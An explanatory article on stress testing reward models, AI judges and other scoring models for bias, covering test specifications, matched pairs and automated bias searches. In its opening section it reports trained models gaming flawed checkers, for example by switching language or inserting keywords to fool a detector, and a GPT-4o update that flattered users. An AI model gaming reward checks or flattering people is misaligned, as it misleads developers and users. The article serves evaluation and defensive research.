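# Stress testing a scoring model for bias and judging whether the changes made in response are adequate

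## What scoring models are and what a stress test asks of them

A scoring model takes an input and returns a score, grade, ranking or verdict that somebody acts on. Lenders use scoring models to decide on loans, and AI developers use them to train and compare chatbots. Bias here means a systematic shift in scores caused by something that should not affect them, such as the length of an answer or the name of an applicant. A stress test deliberately varies the inputs or conditions to expose such failures, which a model's average accuracy can hide.

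### Three kinds of score and what people do with them

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can improve them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a cycle in which developers prompt the language model, rate several of its answers, and update it so that higher-rated answers become more likely. The ratings can draw on several signals at once, and one of these often comes from a reward model, which developers usually train on people's choices between answers. Hardly anyone looks at the individual scores, which matter through their effect on the language model during training.

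An AI judge is a language model that grades answers directly. It takes a question, an answer and a marking guide, and returns a mark from 1 to 10. The marks go into a leaderboard, a safety evaluation or a decision about which version of a product to release. Evaluators rarely measure a judge's reliability systematically or report it beside the results, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the research organisation RAND.

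The third example is a risk score with a cut-off. A lender's model gives each applicant a number, and everyone above 600 gets the loan. Applicants at 598 and 602 have almost the same score, but only the second gets the loan. A bias of five points therefore changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

How much error is acceptable in a score depends on how the score is used. If an AI judge compares two chatbots over a thousand answers and its scores are off by a point at random, most of the error cancels in the averages. A bias that raises both chatbots' scores equally doesn't change the comparison, and a reader who knows about a bias can at least allow for it. None of this helps much when the score is used for training, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including whatever scores well by mistake.

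Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by deliberately planting a different fault in a scoring system for each training run. They trained small language models on sums with long decimals, using a checker that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the scores mostly slowed training. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also mostly slowed training, even though it rejected nearly everything at first. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector.

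Faults that rewarded wrong answers were worse. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker. The "python" fault did more harm because the word came with imitation code and an invented output, while "Certainly" could open a good solution. A checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. One that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

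These faults were planted in a toy task, but Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from 58 studies that whether a model in training can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also show that training can tolerate only so much random error. One model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, against 76% with clean rewards, but a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

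A preference that looks minor in a stress test report can become a visible trait of a product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and the signal scored the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used that personality, but they contained two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

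### Random error, bias and unequal treatment

A scoring model has random error if it gives the same answer a 6, then a 7, then a 6 again. Averaging repeated scores reduces random error but not bias, and a model can be almost perfectly consistent while being badly biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on pairs of answers, presenting each pair in both orders. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21, choosing the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, whereas an impartial judge would choose each position half the time.

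Unequal treatment concerns people. Sometimes it is a bias whose irrelevant feature is a fact about a person. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports an experiment in which three reward models scored identical answers to 127 questions while the user's profile changed. The profile accounted for 7 to 30% of the variation in scores. One model scored the answers highest when the user was distressed and vulnerable, while another scored them lowest for the same user. A developer who chose either model would have adopted its bias unintentionally.

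But a model can also treat groups unequally without responding to group membership. If the training data included few people from a region, the model may predict poorly for them. Changing one detail in an application will not reveal this, so a stress test also needs separate measures that compare groups.

### How 85% agreement can hide a preference for length

In a hypothetical example, human graders pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They choose the longer answer in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. Two AI judges then mark the same pairs.

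| | Agrees where the longer answer is better | Agrees where the shorter answer is better | Total agreement | Times it picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 51 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 85% | 57 |
| Judge B | 60 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 85% | 75 |

Judge A and Judge B are each wrong in 15 of 100 comparisons. Judge A is wrong equally often whichever answer is longer, while all of Judge B's mistakes favor a longer answer over a better, shorter one. A chatbot trained on Judge B's verdicts would learn to pad its answers.

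The table does not prove that length is the cause. Longer answers may also have more headings or a more confident tone, and those features might be affecting Judge B's scores instead. Settling the question requires a matched pair, meaning two versions of one answer that differ only in length.

Real agreement figures deserve similar suspicion. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a standard set for checking AI judges. Chance also inflates agreement. Norman and colleagues calculate that, after correcting for chance, 85% agreement on MT-Bench falls to about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same 21 judges showed almost no correlation between length and verdict under one marking prompt, so length may be a fading problem for current judges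 in at least some settings. The researchers warn against assuming that this holds for other prompts and tasks.

The same problem occurred in a widely used product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. After launch, OpenAI found that the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

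### Where stress tests came from

Two papers from 2020 set out most of the ideas that testers of scoring models now rely on. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the software engineering practice of testing a program only by its inputs and outputs. Two kinds of test in their method, CheckList, apply directly to scoring models. An invariance test changes something in the input that should not affect the output and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test changes something that should affect the output and checks that it moves in the right direction, or at least not in the wrong one.

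They tried both tests on commercial models from 2019 that score the sentiment of a text. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment score, but Google's model failed this test in 20.8% of cases. Adding a line such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet's score more positive, and the same model failed this test in 34.6% of cases. For both tests, the tester only has to know how the scores before and after the change should relate, not the correct score for each tweet.

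*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary accuracy tests miss such failures. Developers normally check a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on that check. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting point, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

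In one example, they built 1,000 versions of a genetic risk score for pressure inside the eye, which differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers each version used. The versions performed about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied far more on people outside that population. A version's performance on the British data barely predicted its performance on the other group. The rank correlation between the two was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

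D'Amour and colleagues used "stress test" to mean an evaluation on specially designed inputs that could disprove a stated expectation about the model. They described three types: comparing performance across subgroups, measuring performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way, and altering individual inputs to see how the output changes. The third type includes CheckList's invariance tests and is best suited to finding out whether a particular feature changes a score.

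Reward models have the same weakness. Berant and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models which performed alike on familiar data could give very different rewards once developers used them to train a language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a starting model and training data but still disagreed substantially about the same answers. When someone deploys only one of the ten, chance variation from its training becomes a consistent tendency in its scores. A stress test result therefore applies only to the model tested, and another model trained the same way needs its own test.

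### The two demands

A stress test for bias checks that the score stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes (stability) and that it changes when real quality changes (sensitivity).

Chen and colleagues give them an exact form. Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on an item x, and T(x) for the same item after an edit. If the edit leaves the correct verdict alone, then J(T(x)) should equal J(x). If the edit alters the correct verdict, the two should differ. S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. (R counts any change, so a judge that raised its mark for a worsened answer would still get credit. CheckList's directional tests are stricter on this point.)

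Whether an edit counts as harmless depends on what the score is for. Making a text more formal is irrelevant when the judge is grading whether a claim fits its evidence, but highly relevant when the judge is grading tone. A small edit isn't necessarily more harmless than a large one, because changing two words can change what a claim means, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

A high S does not imply a high R. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly stable but misses every meaningful change. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in seven real judges, which had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators had confirmed beforehand which edits made a claim overreach. The judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Strengthening a quantifier, for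 example from "some" to "all", changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, while deleting a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21% of the time. The edits were deliberately small and tested one narrow question, so these figures should not be generalized to all judges. But they show how a developer who tests only for stability could make a model less responsive to meaningful changes and mistake that for removing a bias.

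Testers have begun to check both demands in one test suite. Dev and colleagues combine changes of layout, wording and length with rewrites that reverse the correct verdict. On a set of questions about national security and public safety, four judges gave the expected verdict on half of the answers with reversed verdicts on average, and on 72 to 83% of the answers with altered layout. On a second safety set, the gap mostly closed or reversed. Each test had only about ten items, so the exact percentages mean little, but no judge did well on every test.

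A single irrelevant change can distort scores in two separate ways. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests reward models that score a chain of reasoning step by step, altering the chain without changing whether the answer is correct. It measures inflation, where the altered chain scores higher than the original, and whether scores still track correctness across the whole set. A model that added two points to every altered chain would inflate all their scores but still rank correct chains above incorrect ones. That might be harmless when ranking chains that all had the same alteration, but harmful when comparing scores with a fixed cut-off.

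The tester first chooses which biases to look for, then builds items that vary one feature at a time and measures how far the scores move. If they move too far, the developer makes a change, such as to the prompt, the training data or the cut-off. The tester then retests the changed model against a limit agreed beforehand, and someone monitors it in use.

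## Choosing which biases to test for

Which features a score should ignore depends on its purpose. The tester therefore writes a test specification before building any test items. The specification lists features of the input and gives a rule for how the score should respond to each.

### Writing the test specification

Each rule requires the score to ignore a feature, follow it, or follow it only under a stated condition. Here is part of a specification for a hypothetical AI judge that grades the accuracy of answers from a medical information service.

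| Feature | Rule | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which two answers appear | Ignore | The same answer wins after a swap |
| What the user already believes | Ignore | The same answer gets the same score |
| A wrong dose | Follow | The score falls |
| Extra length | Follow only if the added text contains relevant information | Padding earns nothing |
| Advice to see a doctor | Follow only if the symptoms call for it | The score rises for chest pain but not for a paper cut |

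A conditional rule needs at least two tests, one where the condition holds and one where it doesn't. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for length. A reward model may take length into account, but wordiness alone should not make it score a wrong answer above a right one.

Whether a preference counts as a bias can also depend on the question. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured how formatting changed the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Putting an answer into list form raised its score by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of questions, but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. (Reward scores have no natural unit, so these numbers can only be compared with others from the same model.) Numbered steps often do make a how-to guide better, so the larger effect may be partly legitimate.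 A tester whose rule was "ignore lists" would have found almost no effect using only the broad mixture, and might have mistaken a legitimate preference for a bias using only how-to guides. The specification should state which kinds of question each rule covers.

It should also exist before the first result comes in. Once testers have seen that a model gives lists higher scores, they can easily think of a reason why lists are good.

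### Two hard cases: citations and hedged answers

Whether a judge's sensitivity to citations is a bias depends on the task. If the judge marks quiz answers and only the final answer counts, adding or removing a citation should not change the score. In a legal memo, readers need to trace each claim to its source, so a missing citation is a defect. Even then, a citation should raise the score only if the source exists and supports the claim.

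Testing the rule for the memo requires three versions of the same text: one without a citation, one with a supporting citation, and one with a citation in the same format to an irrelevant or invented source. If the judge gives both citations the same bonus, it is responding to how a citation looks. The rule also assumes that the judge can check sources. A judge given only the memo often can't distinguish a real reference from a plausible fake, so its developer should either supply the sources or have someone else check traceability.

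The same measurement can count as a failure under one rule and a success under the other. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, altered 50 good answers in eleven ways that might bias a judge. A wrong or irrelevant reference cut the average score from a GPT-4o judge from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10. For the quiz, that is a severe bias. For the memo, marking down a bad reference is correct. (The size of the drop is odd, because the researchers had kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge had scored 9 or higher.)

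When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official without a source. Wang and colleagues then tested for a broader bias toward answers with specific false details about the event. Adding such details raised the average score by 2.52, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred the version with false details in only 15.6% of pairs.

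For hedged answers, Fein and colleagues write the rule as an ordering, where r is the score:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A correct answer stated directly should score at least as high as the same answer with hedging. Both should score at least as high as any wrong answer, and a wrong answer should not lose marks for expressing doubt.

This ordering rules out a flat penalty or bonus for hedging. Suppose a hedge adds a fixed amount h to any score. The first inequality requires h to be zero or negative, and the last requires it to be zero or positive, so h must be zero. A model can therefore satisfy the ordering by ignoring hedges. Otherwise it has to treat them differently in right and wrong answers, which requires telling the two apart.

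The middle inequality requires that ability, so Fein and colleagues limit the rule to models with some capability on the task. If the model can't answer a question, a failure may reflect that inability rather than bias, so the tester should first check that the model ranks the unhedged answers correctly.

The ordering also assumes that the question has a settled answer and that the hedge carries no information. Fein and colleagues used one stock phrase, an admission of not being entirely sure, for every question. But in a sentence such as "This drug is probably safe in pregnancy, but few trials have included pregnant women," the hedge is informative, and removing it would make the answer worse. For such cases, the specification needs a separate rule that the score should respond to a hedge when the evidence is uncertain.

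Even with the stock phrase, all five reward models in the study favored direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

### The main families of bias

Published tests give the tester a starting list of biases. The effect sizes below come from different scales and set-ups, so the tester can't use them to rank the kinds of bias, but they show that each kind has occurred in a recent model.

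Presentation biases involve length, formatting, tone, confidence and agreement with the user. The evidence on length conflicts. Gao and colleagues found that padding slightly lowered the GPT-4o judge's average score, from 9.12 to 8.78. But when Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, lengthened the worse answer in each pair, the error rates of two small judges rose by an average of 32.3 percentage points. The GPT-4o judge graded one answer at a time with a detailed marking guide, while the small judges chose between two answers, which may explain part of the difference. Fein and colleagues found an older reward model that favors long answers and several newer ones that penalize them. A length test should therefore check for a shift in either direction.

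Formatting can also raise or lower scores. On the broad mixture of questions, bold text raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 0.39 and emojis lowered it by 2.20. To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five models agreed with the user in 24 to 63% of cases.

A second family of biases concerns the claimed source of an answer: who wrote it, who approved it and which authorities it cites. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, added favorable and unfavorable cues to each, and had seven AI judges score the results from 1 to 10. They also tested for bias from length and tone. The table gives the average change in score for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B.

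| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity (most reviewers found the answer helpful, or unhelpful) | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Authority (academic-style citations) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claimed revision (such as a note that someone carefully revised the answer) | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Prestige (a label naming GPT-4, or GPT-2, as the author) | +0.01 | −0.38 |
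| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Unfavorable cues mostly moved scores far more than favorable ones, and all seven judges showed this asymmetry. On average, unfavorable cues lowered scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favorable cues raised them by between 0.02 and 0.24. The average for favorable cues excludes popularity and identity, whose favorable versions backfired. The asymmetry remained when strict marking instructions brought the average score down from about 8.5 to about 5.5, so it did not arise simply because the judges had run out of room at the top of the scale.

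A test for prestige bias needs a favorable label, an unfavorable label, and an unlabeled original to compare them with. Labeling an answer "GPT-4" changed this judge's score by only 0.01, while labeling the same answer "GPT-2" lowered it by 0.38. A tester who tried only "GPT-4" would conclude that the judge has no prestige bias. The size of a bias can also vary by subject. The unfavorable popularity cue lowered scores by 2.46 points on commonsense questions but only 1.03 on questions about medical research.

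The third family of biases involves the language model the judge was built from. Reward models start out as language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten leading open reward models favor different human values depending on the language model they were built from. Writing style also has an influence. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model compared with others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. These biases matter most when the score is used to rank chatbots and one of them is related to the judge.

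### Order and scale

A scoring model can also respond to things that aren't part of the answer, such as its position among several answers. Norman and colleagues' judge, which chose one position 69% of the time, is an extreme case, but Fein and colleagues also found differences of 2 to 28% between positions in reward models.

The marking instructions are another source of biases to test for. They contain a scale, a description of each mark and sometimes a reference answer. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed these parts and kept the answer the same. They had noticed the problem while using a judge to grade a financial advice assistant, when adding one example of an answer worth 4 points shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

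The baseline prompt described the marks from 1 to 5 in ascending order and had no reference answer. Reversing or shuffling the descriptions changed 19 to 28% of GPT-4o's marks, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals changed 16 to 23%. The average shift, including marks that stayed the same, was at most about a third of a point. Smaller judges were usually less stable, and Qwen3-8B changed 46% of its marks on one benchmark when the descriptions ran from 5 down to 1.

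The judge should ignore rubric order and score labels, but the prompt has to use some order and some labels, and the conventional ones are not necessarily the best. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.567 to 0.595 after the descriptions were shuffled, but shuffling made most of the other judges slightly less accurate in most comparisons. A flip rate can show that the judge is unstable, but only a comparison with trusted marks can show which version of the prompt is better.

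This distinction matters especially for reference answers. Adding one labeled with the top mark of 5 changed about 46% of GPT-4o's marks, far more than new labels or a new rubric order did, and improved agreement with human marks. The reference gave the judge useful information, so many of those changes were probably corrections. But references labeled 1 to 4 pulled several judges' scores towards the number on the label. The specification should therefore separate the content of a reference answer, which the judge ought to use, from the number attached to it.

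### Attributes of people

The last family covers attributes of the person who wrote the text, asked the question or is being scored. It includes the bias of the reward models that changed their scores with the user's profile. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, unfavorable labels for the author led to a loss of about 2 points on a benchmark about social stereotypes, compared with 0.55 on school mathematics. But one of the labels was "an extremist", so the figures don't measure how the judge treats ethnicity or gender. A tester should name the exact attributes that matter for the decision, along with details that hint at them, such as a first name or a postcode.

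### A wrongly chosen target

None of these tests checks whether the score measures the right quantity. For example, a score meant to find the sickest patients might actually predict what their care will cost. Changing an irrelevant feature won't reveal this, because a model can give both versions of a matched pair the same cost prediction.

The tester has to compare what the model rewards with the stated purpose. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at OpenAI, that makes this comparison easier. The method trains a language model to write marking guides, and an AI judge applies each guide to pairs of answers. The more closely the judge's choices match the reward model's, the more the training favors similar guides. The result is a readable approximation of what the reward model rewards.

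For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, one of the best guides placed concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Another reward model, trained on people's judgments of how web pages look, scored a page with broken buttons above one with the same content but a worse layout. That ranking was correct by the standard of its training data, because the raters had compared appearance. A developer who wants to train a model to build working web pages needs a different target or a second score for function.

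The guides are only approximate. For the chat users' reward model, they matched about 76% of its choices on new pairs. A strange priority in a guide is a good reason to investigate, but a sensible guide doesn't prove the target is right.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

A scoring model can have biases that a sensible tester wouldn't think to list. For example, Wang and colleagues found that for questions about politics, Skywork-V2-8B often scored an answer higher when it had three spaces between words instead of one.

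Their search starts with a language model that reads scored answers and proposes features that might earn a high score. Other models rewrite answers with and without each feature. The search keeps features that the reward model scores higher and an AI judge rates lower, then tries variations on them. In this case, one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, so the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors". Typos lowered the score, and so did the first variation, doubled words. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91, and the search ended at triple spaces. Chatbots rarely add extra spaces, so training might never exploit this fault, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict which faults training will exploit.

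BiasScope, the method of Lai and colleagues, searches for biases in AI judges that compare two answers.

1. The search begins with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A larger language model, the teacher, rewrites each worse answer to show one of the biases while trying to keep it the worse answer.
2. The judge under test picks a winner in each pair and explains why.
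3. Where the judge picks the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes the biases behind them, merges similar ones and drops those already on the list.
5. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set. If the judge's error rate is higher than on the original test set, the candidate joins the list.
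6. The search repeats with the longer list, for up to four rounds.

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven small and medium-sized judges and found between 14 and 48 biases in each, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source's wording exactly. Some of these biases carry over to larger models. Ten of the smallest judge's biases were used to build a harder benchmark, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. That figure overstates GPT-4o's everyday error rate, because the benchmark contains only items that another strong model had already got wrong.

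The check in step 5 is lenient, since a single extra error can put a candidate on the list. The teacher may also improve the worse answer by accident. Lai and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of pairs with two equivalent answers rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

Their check on length is less reassuring. On another dataset, the rewriting raised the Llama judge's error rate by 21.5 percentage points, but by only 3 points when the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. They take the remaining increase as evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, which seems right, but length could still explain most of the effect. Cutting an answer can also remove the planted bias, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect is due to length. BiasScope's output is best treated as a list of candidate biases, each of which still needs to be tested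 with its own matched pairs.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. The method starts with two answers that a reward model has scored differently. An explainer, a language model trained for the purpose, proposes a feature that might account for the gap, such as a more formal style. A second language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. If rewriting improved both answers, both scores would rise and the explanation would fail. The researchers use both passing and failing explanations to train the explainer further.

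Even after this training, only 38 to 48% of its explanations passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35 to 38% of the time. A plausible explanation of why an answer scored well is therefore more likely to fail the test than to pass it, so a tester shouldn't accept one without running the test.

To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They used rewritten answers to filter the explanations and grouped the remaining ones into six candidate biases. These included padding and polished language, which were familiar, and more specific biases such as repeating the user's details back to them or adding related topics nobody had asked about.

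A candidate called "credibility through quantified uncertainty" shows why the results of a search have to be taken back to the specification. In the example, an answer that predicts about 70% accuracy gains the remark that the writer is roughly 80 to 90% confident. The remark improves the answer if that range comes from data, but adds nothing if the writer made it up. The search can establish that the reward model scores such remarks higher, but the tester still has to write a rule that depends on where the range came from.

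Some failures don't fit a short description. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for them without naming any feature. They have a language model write an acceptable answer word by word, steering it towards those likely next words that the reward model scores low, so that a good answer gets a low score. Reversing the procedure produces bad answers with high scores. Someone still has to work out what the failures have in common.

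### Looking for bias inside the model

Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens inside a judge when a cue changes its score. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. They recorded these points for the same answer with and without a cue. The cue moved the point in a consistent direction, which differed between types of bias.

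The researchers then changed the numbers directly. Adding the direction for a bias to an ordinary answer's numbers produced the biased score without any change to the text, and subtracting it from a biased answer's numbers brought the score close to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, though the researchers do not claim that the bias works only through it.

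Using the direction for a different type of bias moved scores 2 to 2.5 times less than using the matching direction, but about 3 to 4.5 times more than using a random one. The types of bias therefore partly overlap inside the model, and a judge that passes a test for one type may still fail a test for another.

These directions can also serve as a warning signal. A simple detector built on them predicted which answers the judge would mark down because of a cue, with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on three benchmarks not used to build it. A language model given only the text reached about 0.63. The seven types of bias in the test were not new, however, so the result doesn't show that the detector would detect an unknown one. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial judge usually don't have.

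### Why the list is never complete

A search can add biases to the list, but it can't show that the list is complete. Wang and colleagues tested the first step of their method by planting known biases in a reward model. It could find a planted bias even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bias itself. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the relevant feature, since the search then had little to compare. In the main search, biases survived the final checks in only 7 of 20 topics. The researchers think they probably caught anything obvious and widespread, but not everything.

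BiasScope found fewer new biases in each round, but this may not mean it had found nearly all of them, because the count depends on the amount of data and the choice of teacher. In a single round on another dataset, it found 12 biases in one judge with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it. For two other judges, the count rose from 11 to 21 and from 14 to 22. BiasScope found 29 biases in the Llama judge with one teacher and 9 with another.

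A search that stops finding biases has exhausted only what one teacher can find in one dataset. The number of biases found depends on the teacher and the dataset as well as the judge, so a judge with 14 known biases is not necessarily fairer than one with 29. Anyone who reports such a search should name the teacher, the questions and the number of rounds, so that later testers know where to look next.

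## Building test items that change one thing at a time

Each rule in the specification needs matched pairs that differ in only one feature. If the rule is to ignore that feature, both versions should get the same score on average. Changing only one feature is difficult. For example, if padding an answer also adds a useful fact, the judge may give it a higher score because of the fact rather than the length.

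### Three ways to make a matched pair

The simplest method adds a fixed cue and leaves the answer untouched. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, put one sentence after each of two answers, for example dating the first to 2025 and the second to 1950, then swapped the sentences. Six judges each compared 100 pairs of creative writing. They chose the first answer 9 to 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. Their written explanations mentioned the date at most 5% of the time, so a tester who only read the explanations would have missed the bias.

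A fixed cue can't change the quality of the text, and a program can confirm that the text is the same in both versions. The same control works for changes to the marking prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers byte-for-byte identical in one experiment while changing the worked examples in the judge's prompt, so any change in the verdict came from the examples.

But a cue may affect a judge simply by being there. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a test that put irrelevant labels on two answers from the same language model. The labels shifted four judges towards one side by 0.18 to 0.49, where 0 means no effect. A tester should try a meaningless label as well as the real one and compare their effects. Fixed cues also suit only features that can be stated beside an answer, such as its author or date.

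Length, tone and structure are part of the text, so testing them requires rewriting it. Testers usually use a language model for this, as Ye, Wang and colleagues did in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), an early test of twelve biases. To test for length bias, Xu and colleagues prompted a model to add a few explanatory or linking phrases while keeping the meaning. A model can rewrite thousands of answers to vary almost any describable feature, but the tester relies on the model not changing anything else.

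The third method damages a good answer in a controlled way, so that the tester knows which version should win without asking people to label anything. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, does this with five simple rules:

- cut off the final sentences
- shuffle the sentences
- change the numbers
- remove names
- add repeated sentences at the end

The last rule makes the worse answer the longer one. A judge that prefers the longer answer can't be rewarding extra information, because there is none. KC also applies the method to transcripts of AI agents, which record the agents' steps and tool use. Nine more rules damage a transcript, for example by inserting a call to a made-up tool, changing a value the agent passes to a tool, or repeating steps.

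KC tried the text rules on one small judge, showing it each pair in both orders. When the judge picked a winner, it picked the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili pairs. These figures come from only ten original answers per language, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement of the judge.

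Damaging an answer in a controlled way tests whether the scoring model is sensitive to quality, which a fixed cue can't test. However, the expected verdict is right only if the damage made the answer worse. Changing numbers has no effect on an answer that contains none, and shuffling sentences has no effect on a one-sentence answer. A rule that finds names by their capital letters will find none in Hindi or Arabic, because their scripts have no capitals.

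A program can catch such failures by comparing the two texts. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested this on 50 sentences containing numbers. A script changed the first number in 30 of them and deliberately skipped the other 20, and the comparison correctly identified all 50 as changed or unchanged. Ballı also notes that rule-based damage can read unnaturally and includes only the kinds of error that someone programmed. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, have a language model do the damage. That allows subtler errors, but a simple text comparison can no longer show that the damage worked.

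### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

The harness by Dev and colleagues combines rewriting and controlled damage in one open-source program.

1. It loads sample answers from an existing benchmark and puts them in a common format.
2. A language model writes variants of each answer.
3. A second model checks that each variant deserves the intended verdict.
4. A person can accept, edit or reject each variant.
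5. The judge marks the variants, and the harness reports how often its marks match the expected ones.

In the published experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote the variants of ordinary answers and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. When Gemini 3 Pro returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own variants instead. The check was less independent for those items, which makes the human review more important.

| Test | What changes | What the judge should do |
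|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The answer now deserves the opposite verdict | Change its verdict |
| Layout | Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | Give the same mark |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | Give the same mark |
| Length | A longer or shorter version with the same content | Give the same mark |
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Give the same mark |
| Ordinal levels | New answers written to earn each mark on the scale | Give the intended mark |
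| Edited agent transcripts | The agent's messages now break, or satisfy, the marking guide | Fail, or pass, the transcript |

For the ordinal test, the harness tracks which marks it has covered. If the checking model judges that a new answer does not match its intended mark, the generator produces another with more randomness.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. For agent transcripts, they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's marks often contradicted its own reasoning. The four benchmarks covered national security, harmful content, student essays and agents given harmful tasks. Most tests had 10 to 16 items, to limit cost and keep human review manageable, and Dev and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

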